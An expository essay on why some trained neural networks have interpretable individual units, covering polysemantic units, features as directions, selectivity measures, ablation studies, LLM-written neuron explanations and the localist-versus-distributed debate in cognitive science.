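# Why some trained networks have interpretable individual units and others do not

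## Units, features and the axes of a layer

An artificial neural network is a program that computes with many simple elements called units. While the network processes an image or a passage of text, each unit takes on a single number, its activation, and a unit fires when its activation is high. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, and usually nobody assigns a particular unit a job. Even so, in some trained networks a person can name what makes a unit fire, while in others most units fire for a mix of unrelated things.

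Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, found a unit that appears to fire precisely on text in base64, an encoding that turns binary data into strings of letters and digits and is often found in web addresses. The unit belongs to a small language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Because the model has only one layer, the unit can only raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the unit's outgoing weights through to the output and found that it raises the scores of random-looking mixed-case fragments and lowers those of common English words. The unit's effect on the output therefore fits the same description as the text that activates it. However, this model used an unusual activation function chosen to encourage such units, so the example can't be treated as a random sample from ordinary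 networks.

The standard example of a unit that responds to several unrelated things is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the method that revealed this, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise one unit's activation, producing several images that differ from each other. For this unit, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) list cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They reject the idea that these share some subtle property, because the generated images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A shared property can't be ruled out entirely, as Elhage and colleagues concede, but it is simpler to suppose that the unit responds to several unrelated properties.

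A unit that responds to one thing is called monosemantic, and a unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. InceptionV1 has both kinds. Its monosemantic units include one for dogs' heads at any angle and families of units for curves at different orientations. Polysemantic units make it harder to work out how a network computes. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two units with five meanings each is effectively 25 connections, which can't be considered separately.

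### What a unit computes

A unit takes the activations x₁, x₂, … of earlier units, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias, b), and passes the total through an activation function σ:

u = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The earlier unit excites this one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A layer is a set of units at the same stage of the computation. For a given input, the activations of a layer with n units form a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space with one axis for each unit. Each unit's activation is one coordinate of that point.

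The activation function has to bend somewhere. If it were a straight line, a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum, however many layers there were. The simplest function in wide use is the rectified linear unit:

ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

It passes positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a smoothed relative:

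GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is at most x. GELU turns a total of 3 into almost exactly 3, a total of 1 into 0.84, and a total of −1 into −0.16, whereas ReLU would turn −1 into 0. Both functions act on each unit's total separately.

Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended GELU because it gave lower errors, for instance a median of 7.89% against 8.16% for ReLU on a standard set of small colour images. They did not consider how easily a person could interpret the resulting units. Interpretability did not guide later choices either, so if units in ordinary networks are easy to interpret, that is a by-product.

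### Where the units sit

In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, a layer's activity is a grid with a list of numbers at every position in the image. Each place in that list is a channel, which the network computes with the same weights at every position. Researchers usually use "unit" here to mean the whole channel. The connection from one channel to another is a small patch of weights instead of a single number. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5×5 patch that links an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one in the next stage, and found strong positive weights laid out along the shape of the curve. They could interpret these weights because they could interpret the units at both ends.

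Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are arranged differently. For each token in the text the network keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers (the initials stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on each token separately, and most questions about single units in language models concern these layers. In the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use, with normalisation steps left out, an MLP layer adds to the stream h the quantity

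W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ takes weighted sums of the stream, σ acts on each sum, and W₂ maps the results to a vector that the layer can add back to the stream. The units are the entries of σ(W₁h + b₁). Each unit's row of W₁ determines what it responds to, and its column of W₂ determines what it contributes when it fires.

The middle layer of an MLP is wide. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put the typical ratio at four units for every dimension of the residual stream. They also point out that no activation function acts on the stream itself, so one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Every coordinate of the stream would then hold a different number. For this reason, researchers seldom expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything,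 though they do ask whether single MLP units do.

Many recent models use a gated version of the MLP layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single weighted sum with two, passed one of them through an activation function, and multiplied the results unit by unit. In the SwiGLU variant, that function is Swish, x times the logistic sigmoid of x, which has much the same shape as GELU. A gated unit can reach large negative values as well as large positive ones, since either factor can change the sign, so someone inspecting it has both extremes to examine. Shazeer reported better predictions on held-out text but offered no explanation, attributing the success to "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has since become a standard component of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

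### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a number used to count people. The network doesn't have to represent each feature with a single unit. On the prevailing view, a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a fixed set of proportions across the units. If a single unit has all the weight, the direction is that unit's axis and the feature is unit-aligned.

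Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activity of a layer as a sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Their main argument for expecting this arrangement comes from the way layers work. A unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, and a weighted sum is precisely what it takes to pick out one direction and respond to it. If the network stored the feature in some more tangled way, it would need more than one step to get it back.

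*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute, but for the same reason it tells us little about any particular feature. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

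There is less agreement on what counts as a feature. The *Toy Models* paper considers three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too broad, and "anything a person can understand" excludes properties that networks may detect but people have no concept for. The third, which the paper tentatively favours but acknowledges is slightly circular, defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. This circularity is a more serious problem when explaining why some units are interpretable, because the definition assumes that networks with enough room end up with one feature per unit. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define a feature without reference to units, as a component that does not break down into simpler independent factors.

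### Two codes for the same information

Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent two features: a, how strongly the image suggests a cat, and b, how strongly it suggests a car. The network could put one feature on each unit, so that unit 1 holds a and unit 2 holds b. Or it could mix them, so that unit 1 holds (a+b)/√2 and unit 2 holds (a−b)/√2. Geometrically the mixed code turns the two feature directions until each lies at 45 degrees to the unit axes. (Strictly it is a 45-degree rotation plus a flip of one axis, and the flip changes nothing that matters here.)

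| Image | One feature per unit (unit 1, unit 2) | Mixed (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat only (a=1, b=0) | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Car only (a=0, b=1) | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Both (a=1, b=1) | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a unit in the next layer computes the sum pa + qb, for some numbers p and q. It can do this from the first code with weights p and q, or from the mixed code with weights (p+q)/√2 and (p−q)/√2, so the two codes are interchangeable for the rest of the network. The squares of the two weights add up to p² + q² in both cases, so even a training rule that penalises large squared weights does not favour either code.

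The two codes look very different to a person who inspects units one at a time. In the first code, unit 1 is a cat detector. In the mixed code, the images that excite unit 1 most are those with a cat and a car together, followed by images of just a cat or just a car in no particular order, so it looks just like the puzzling unit in InceptionV1. Unit 2 is also hard to interpret, because it has zero activation both for an empty street and for a cat sitting on a car bonnet. Yet the layer has lost no information, since anyone who knew to add the two activations and divide by √2 would recover the cat feature's value exactly.

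Polysemantic units can arise when feature directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the units. Bereska and Gavves list this as the most trivial way for them to arise. For example, two features can share two units, so the layer has enough units for its features. In superposition, by contrast, a network represents more features than it has units, so the feature directions have to overlap.

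One could object that the algebra is symmetrical, because if "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are the real features, the mixed code becomes the clean one. The *Toy Models* paper discusses this pair and says that cat and car are features while the sum and difference seem like mixtures. That judgement seems right, but it depends on something outside the layer, either human concepts or the fact that cats and cars appear independently of each other in photographs.

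The two codes are interchangeable only if nothing but weighted sums acts on the two coordinates. A ReLU applied to the mixed code would turn every negative value of unit 2 into zero. A car of strength 2 would then be indistinguishable from a cat and a car of strength 1 each, because both inputs would produce (1.41, 0). An activation function can therefore make some axes more useful to a network than others.

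### From one unit per thing to many

Such codes range from localist to distributed, with sparse codes in between. In a localist code, each unit stands for one thing, so a reader can interpret it on its own. In a sparse code, each thing activates a small share of the units, and each unit takes part in relatively few patterns. In a distributed code, each thing is represented by a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Cognitive scientists have long argued over where on this scale brains and models of the mind belong. A network's place on the scale can depend on which represented things are considered. Barez and colleagues recall that Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 network learned distributed representations of concepts, while its individual units encoded nameable features of those concepts.

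The contrast between the base64 unit and the cat-and-car unit raises three questions. The first is what counts as an interpretable unit and how to measure it, given that a unit may fire most strongly on one thing and more weakly on a dozen others. The second is why features ever align with units in trained networks, since a mixed code can serve the rest of a network as well as a clean one, and why they so often don't. The evidence on how often they align has changed. In 2022 the *Toy Models* paper described clean units as seemingly rare in large language models, whereas Barez and colleagues cite recent findings that the wide middle of the MLP layer is more readable than the residual stream around it. The third question is whether people who want to read a network, and who sometimes also choose its architecture and training, could produce readable units on purpose, and how much performance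 the network would lose.

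## What counts as an interpretable unit, and how it is measured

Calling a unit a dog detector can mean that it fires more for dogs than for anything else, that "dog" is a good description of what makes it fire, or that the network relies on it to recognise dogs. A unit can satisfy one of these claims without the others. It may respond very selectively to a texture nobody has a word for. People may agree on a name for a unit that does not fire for most examples of the thing they named. A unit may also fire only for dogs while several other units carry the same information, so that switching it off does not affect how well the network recognises dogs.

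Elhage and colleagues checked both the input and the output side of the base64 unit, but researchers check most units much less thoroughly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats faithfulness to the model's actual computation as the one essential requirement for an explanation, and warns that features can be appealing but fail to account for the model's behaviour.

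### Measures of selectivity

A common measure comes from neuroscience by way of Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They average a unit's activation over each class of image, then compare the highest class mean with the mean for all the other classes:

class selectivity index = (mean for best class − mean for the rest) / (mean for best class + mean for the rest)

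For ReLU units, whose activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same mean activation for every class) to 1 (active for only one class).

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images show dogs, and that a unit fires strongly on 9 of the dogs and on 30 other images. Its mean activation is 1.0 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else, so its selectivity index is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. Its hit rate, the share of dogs that make it fire, is 0.9. Both values suggest a dog detector, but the unit's precision, the share of firings that come from dogs, is only 9/39, or 0.23. The unit fires on just 3% of the other images, but dogs are so rare that these false firings outnumber the correct ones.

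Papers use these terms differently because some treat the description as the predictor and the unit's firing as the thing to predict. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) both do this, so what they call recall is precision as defined above, and what they call precision is the hit rate.

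Oikarinen and colleagues also proposed choosing between measures by checking whether the score falls when the description gets worse. In one test, they took correct descriptions and removed half of the labels at random, which mimics a description that is too narrow. In another, they added labels that did not belong, which mimics one that is too broad. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate) and the overlap score (the number of images that are in the category and make the unit fire, divided by the number that are in the category, make the unit fire, or both). They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable.

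The dog unit shows the problem with the others. The last column gives the average result when only five of the ten dogs, chosen at random, are labelled "dog".

| Measure | All ten dogs labelled | Random five labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Overlap | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Removing half the labels barely changes the index, because a random half of the dogs has about the same mean activation as all of them, and five unlabelled dogs barely raise the average of 995 images. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the plain difference between the two means also fails their tests. Precision has the opposite weakness. It doesn't penalize a label for being too broad, since widening the category from "dogs" to "animals" could only raise it.

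A much stricter test requires the unit's weakest response to any member of a category to exceed its strongest response to any non-member. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, count a unit as a local code only if it passes this test or its reverse, in which the unit responds less to every member than to any non-member. The dog unit fails because it misses a single dog. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, found that the common measures bunch units at the bottom or the top of the scale, so strict and lenient measures both have trouble telling ordinary units apart.

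### The monarch butterfly unit

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported that a network trained only to classify scenes, such as bedrooms, develops units that detect objects. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most, asked people what the activating patches had in common, and counted the unit as a detector if more than 75% of the patches fitted that description.

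Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same units. They recorded about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, while it processed the 721,536 images it classified correctly. In the last of these layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. No unit in any of the layers passed the strict localist test. Even for the best unit in the network, only 8% of the images in its preferred class activated it more strongly than every image from the other classes did.

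One unit looked like a monarch butterfly detector, with an index of 0.92 and monarchs in 59 of its top 60 images. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the data, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. When Gale and colleagues lowered the threshold to best balance hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else. This is partly because monarchs are rare, making up about one image in 580. A unit that fired on just 1% of the other images would produce nearly six false alarms for every monarch in the data.

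They concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They grant that the word "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, and that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere. The second concession seems important because all these measures compare units with the classes in the training labels, and a unit can be a perfect detector of something else. For example, if 120 of 1,000 equally common classes are dog breeds, a unit that responds equally to every dog and to nothing else has a precision below 1% for any single breed, even though it is easy to interpret. The results of Gale and colleagues are therefore strong evidence against units that stand for whole ImageNet classes, but much weaker evidence against units for wing patterns, or for dogs' heads like the one in InceptionV1.

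### Finding out what to call a unit

One response is to use a richer vocabulary than the training labels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored units against a large collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. For each image, the method marks the region where a channel is highly active and compares it with the region that carries a given label. The score is again an overlap, counted in pixels:

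overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

The unit takes the name of the best-scoring concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each would exceed it by sharing eight pixels. The score also depends on the catalogue of about 1,200 concepts, so a unit that responds selectively to something outside the catalogue gets no name. A major advantage of the method is that it tests every unit in every network the same way, which allowed Bau and colleagues to compare architectures and training methods, and to test whether units are easier to name than random mixtures of units.

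A unit labeled by its overlap score may fail other tests of that label. Gale and colleagues examined the units with the best overlap scores for "bus" in three larger networks. On average, these units responded more strongly to buses than to other images, but none reached 75% precision among its top 60 images.

Other methods ask people directly instead of using a catalogue. Gale and colleagues generated 100 images to excite each of several thousand AlexNet units and asked volunteers whether the images showed a common object. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, which training had assigned to classes, but for only 4% and 3% of the units in two hidden layers. When the volunteers agreed on a name, it often didn't match the results of other measures. They called one unit "dogs", and the photograph that excited it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest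 mean activation was computer monitors. The test was hard to pass because volunteers had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so even a good curve detector would have failed.

A person can also understand a unit without having a word for it, if they can predict when it will fire. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues that measures this. Participants see nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. The unit's score is the percentage of correct choices; guessing would give about 50%. Photographs helped people more than generated images of the kind that revealed the cat-and-car unit.

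The human experiment cost $12,000, so Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a program that picks whichever new image looks more like the nine images that strongly activate the unit. The program agreed with people moderately well in the early layers of one network. Its accuracy fell when Klindt and colleagues made the test harder by choosing new images with less extreme activations. A high score on the easier test is therefore evidence mainly about the top of a unit's activation range.

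Language models have too many units for people to practically inspect, so researchers use other language models to interpret them. In OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 writes a short description of a unit from passages marked with the unit's activations. A model then uses only that description to predict the unit's activation on each token of new passages. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI released descriptions for all 307,200 units of GPT-2 XL. Most scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

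Huang and colleagues audited 300 descriptions drawn at random from those top scorers. They had another model write sentences containing things that fit each description, and searched a large corpus for text on which the unit fired. On average, a unit fired on 64% of the things that fit its description, and only 50% of the things it fired on fit the description. A unit described as "days of the week" did not fire on a mention of Thursday but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 units, higher scores from GPT-4 did not go with better audit results (the correlation was −0.1).

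A unit can also be described with a graph instead of an English sentence. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) starts with passages that excite a unit, removes the words that make no difference, substitutes likely alternatives for the rest, and builds a graph of the patterns that still excite the unit. The graph might record, for example, that a unit fires on "except" after certain other words. Because a program can run the graph on new text, its predictions are exact and easy to check. However, the test passages came from the same top 20 examples as the passages used to build the graph, so the check does not cover text that excites the unit weakly or not at all.

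### Why the strongest examples mislead

Huang and colleagues trace the inflated GPT-4 scores to a similar choice of examples. OpenAI computed each score on ten passages, five that strongly activated the unit and five drawn at random from the corpus. Suppose a unit fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is half wrong, but the top passages can't reveal the mistake because they all contain "2000", and the five random passages are very unlikely to contain "2001". Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation passes their tests on a full data set but fails them on this mixture of top and random examples.

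An explanation that fits all of a unit's top examples may hold only for the data set they came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and looked for the sentences that made a given number largest. For number 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia reported events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had only one of these data sets would have been convinced that its pattern explained the number.

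Bolukbasi and colleagues showed pairs of annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were randomly chosen or were the ones that most activated a coordinate or direction. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they found patterns about as often (82%) for random directions, which mix all the coordinates. A single coordinate showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four data sets.

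Their explanation starts from the fact that the model places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common. The four data sets also occupy different regions, so each supplies a different group of neighbours. Annotators' eagerness to find patterns adds to the effect, and one annotator reported more patterns than the sets of sentences they had examined.

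The 768 numbers are coordinates of the model's final output for a sentence, not MLP units, so the experiment doesn't measure how often MLP units produce the illusion. It does show that a clear theme in the top ten examples is weak evidence, because random directions have themes too. Some patterns were not illusions, though. For about 27% of the pairs of a coordinate and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the coordinate within a given data set. The trend held in all four data sets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce.

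Testing on several data sets helps only if the data can distinguish between the candidate explanations. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a unit that seems to represent lung opacity but actually responds to one hospital's markings. If every opaque lung in the test data came from that hospital, no score computed on those data could distinguish between the two explanations.

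### Whether the network uses the unit

The methods so far all compare a unit's activation with the input. To find out how the network uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit's activation. The simplest way is ablation, in which they fix the activation at zero or at its average and measure any loss in the network's performance.

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time, setting them to zero, in networks trained on handwritten digits, on small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 data set) and on ImageNet. They tested whether removing units with a high class selectivity index did the most damage. For digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so a unit's selectivity predicted almost nothing about its importance. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, although the early layers accounted for nearly all of that relationship.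 They suggested that selective units might even harm a network, and that studying a network through its most selective units could be misleading.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Such losses barely show in the average because a 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a unit with a higher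 selectivity index tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class.

A measure that takes the worst of 365 results should be treated with some caution, since the worst of many noisy numbers tends to be large. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by also removing random directions in the same layer, which reduced accuracy on individual classes less than removing units did. They also confirmed the low correlation that Morcos and colleagues found. The two findings are compatible because selective units matter mainly to a few classes, so averaging over all classes can obscure their effect.

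Selectivity is still an unreliable guide to what a unit specialises in. Zhou and colleagues used units' selectivity for each class to predict which class removing a unit would hurt most. They were right in 38% of cases, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes. Martin likewise found that the class a unit matters most for is rarely the class it is most selective for.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation measures only the effect of removing a unit from a network that trained with the unit in place. If other units duplicate its work, removing it does no harm, even if that work is important. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found this kind of redundancy. Ablation also cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units at all.

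Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. Training normally minimises a measure of classification error. They added a term that rewards or penalises selectivity:

loss = classification error − α × (mean class selectivity index)

Training reduces selectivity when α is negative and increases it when α is positive. In the image classifier ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Lowering it further to 0.12 returned accuracy to its starting level. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2 points. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, and at the highest setting ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

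The network could have kept its class selectivity under the penalty by rotating its features, so that combinations of units were selective instead of single units, as in the mixed cat-and-car code. Leavitt and Morcos checked by searching each layer for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum fell as the penalty grew, though it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. So the penalty mostly removed class selectivity instead of moving it into combinations of units.

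These experiments show that image classifiers don't need much of the class selectivity they normally learn, but not that they can do without interpretable units. A unit for curves or wheels is easy to interpret but may have a low index because many classes contain curves and wheels. The damage from raising selectivity also doesn't show that interpretability hurts performance, because rewarding a high index pushes even early layers to separate the final classes, when they normally detect edges and textures that all classes share. Morcos and colleagues had already cautioned that they measured selectivity for classes, not features.

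Later work suggests that whether class selectivity helps a network depends on the stage of training and the kind of images it is tested on. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning during the first few passes through the data, which may be why networks end up with more of it than they need. It also cites a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, which found that more selectivity made networks harder to fool with deliberately altered images, while less selectivity helped them cope with natural distortions.

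Huang and colleagues tested units in the language model GPT-2 XL with a more specific intervention than ablation. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a supposed year unit with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the unit carried the year, the answer should have changed to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that single units played the roles their descriptions implied, although a unit that shares its role with others would also fail this test.

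Tests of this kind are now part of routine scoring. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) scores a description in three ways: whether text written from it activates the feature, whether it picks out known activating examples, and whether it matches the text a model produces when an experimenter turns the feature up. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses similar scores, with a language model as the judge. A description can do well on activating examples and badly on the model's output, so readers can't tell from a single interpretability score whether the description captures what activates the unit, how the unit affects the output, or both.

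## Localist and distributed codes in cognitive science

Long before anyone looked inside an image classifier, psychologists and neuroscientists argued about whether a single neuron in the brain represents a word or face, or whether each word or face corresponds to a pattern over many neurons. They used artificial networks as models of the mind, and some of them recorded from the units of those networks the way physiologists record from neurons. Those recordings are evidence about when training produces interpretable units and what we can conclude from finding one.

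In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, in which perceiving something consists of activity in a fairly small number of neurons from a very large, mostly silent population. Each active neuron signals something meaningful. An exaggerated version of this idea is the grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. The name comes from a joke that Jerome Lettvin told his students, retold by Carl Zimmer in Discover (2009). In it, a surgeon removes all of a man's "mother cells", leaving him able to remember his mother's blintzes but not who cooked them. The surgeon then turns to grandmother cells.

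Real neurons can be surprisingly selective. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) recount how, in 1969, Charles Gross and two colleagues found a neuron in a macaque's temporal cortex that responded selectively to images of hands. Gross later said he had been nervous about calling it a "hand cell". He suspected that other researchers ignored the finding for a decade because they didn't believe it.

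The opposing view came from the parallel distributed processing (PDP) school. In the 1980s, its researchers modelled reading, memory and perception with small trained networks, the forerunners of today's deep networks. Plaut and McClelland's *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010) takes its definitions of localist and distributed codes from a 1986 chapter by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart.

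In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) list the usual reasons for preferring distributed codes. These codes give similar things similar patterns, so a network can respond sensibly to new inputs. Losing a few units does a little damage everywhere instead of wiping out one item. The same number of units can also represent more things.

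Mike Page, a psychologist, defended localist codes in 2000 with a "localist manifesto". *Localist models are compatible with information measures* (Page, 2017) restates his definition, under which a model is localist for words if every familiar word has at least one unit that reaches its maximum activation for that word. Such a model can still use distributed codes for letters or meanings. The unit can also respond to other things. In Page's example, a neuron for his great-aunt would respond quite strongly to his grandmother because the two looked alike.

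This makes Page's definition weaker than the one most people have in mind when they hope to interpret a single unit. If the great-aunt neuron is half active, the person in view could be the grandmother, or perhaps the great-aunt in bad light, and an observer would have to check other neurons to tell which.

### Localist for which things

Plaut and McClelland point out that a code is localist or distributed only relative to the things it represents. Their example is a 1981 model of reading by McClelland and Rumelhart, which has one layer of units for letters in each position and another for whole words. The word "time" activates four letter units, each of which is also active for many other words. The letter layer is therefore localist for letters and distributed for words.

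In image classifiers too, a unit for dogs' heads can belong to a code that is localist for dogs' heads and distributed for breeds.

### Bowers's argument from selective neurons

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, revived the dispute with *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some neurons respond very selectively to familiar words, faces or objects.
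2. Localist theories predict such neurons.
3. Distributed theories say that nobody can interpret a single unit on its own.
4. So the recordings favour localist theories.

Bowers said he aimed only to show that the findings are compatible with localist models. But he has also argued for the stronger conclusion, and his critics attacked each of its premises.

Some neurons are highly selective. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus, responded to particular people, objects or scenes. One responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Nobody disputes the recordings, but it is hard to know how selective a neuron is when an experimenter can test it with only a small number of pictures. The same group later estimated that each familiar thing activates about two in every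 1,000 neurons in the region, which would be about 2 million of its roughly one billion neurons. They concluded that each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 different things.

Such a neuron could be mistaken for a grandmother cell. Suppose it responds to 0.5% of the things a person knows, and an experimenter shows pictures of 100 of those things, chosen at random. The neuron has a 61% chance of responding to none of them, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one, and a 9% chance of responding to more than one. Of the neurons like this that respond at all, more than three quarters would respond to only one of the 100, even though each would respond to at least 50 things if the person knows at least 10,000.

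Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that the arithmetic rules this out, because the estimate is that a neuron responds to between 0.2% and 1% of distinct things. If that share were a single person, the patient could be familiar with at most 500 people and things in total.

In the title of a 2008 article, Quian Quiroga and colleagues describe coding in the medial temporal lobe as sparse but not "grandmother-cell" coding. Two of them, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman, answered Bowers directly in a 2010 comment, *Measuring sparseness in the brain*. Bowers has since complained that his critics keep testing the wrong thing. He repeats in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the theory is only about familiar items, and Bowers, Martin and Gale argue in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother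 Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* that the issue is how the brain identifies familiar stimuli. This is a fair reply to experiments with strangers' faces, but not to the estimate for the medial temporal lobe, which already concerns familiar things.

In most localist theories, several copies of a unit stand for the same thing, and each copy also responds somewhat to similar things. In the 1981 reading model, for example, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue". Plaut and McClelland point out that we should therefore expect each thing to activate several neurons, and each neuron to respond to several things, under both localist and distributed theories. Recordings of activity can't easily distinguish between the two.

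Page makes a similar point about evidence for distributed codes. In 1996 Larry Abbott, Edmund Rolls and Martin Tovee recorded from 14 neurons in macaque temporal cortex while the monkeys looked at 20 faces. The number of faces that the researchers could tell apart from the responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and they concluded that the code was "truly distributed". Page objects that graded localist neurons would produce the same growth. A neuron that stands for his great-aunt, for example, would respond strongly to his grandmother and hardly at all to a large wrestler, so it would help an observer tell those two apart even though it stands for neither. He then reproduced the result with 110 face patterns in a simulated network that he had built to be localist.

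Page's argument seems right, but it also weakens the case for localist codes. If a localist code can produce recordings that look distributed, localist theories don't make a very definite prediction, so finding selective neurons can support them only a little.

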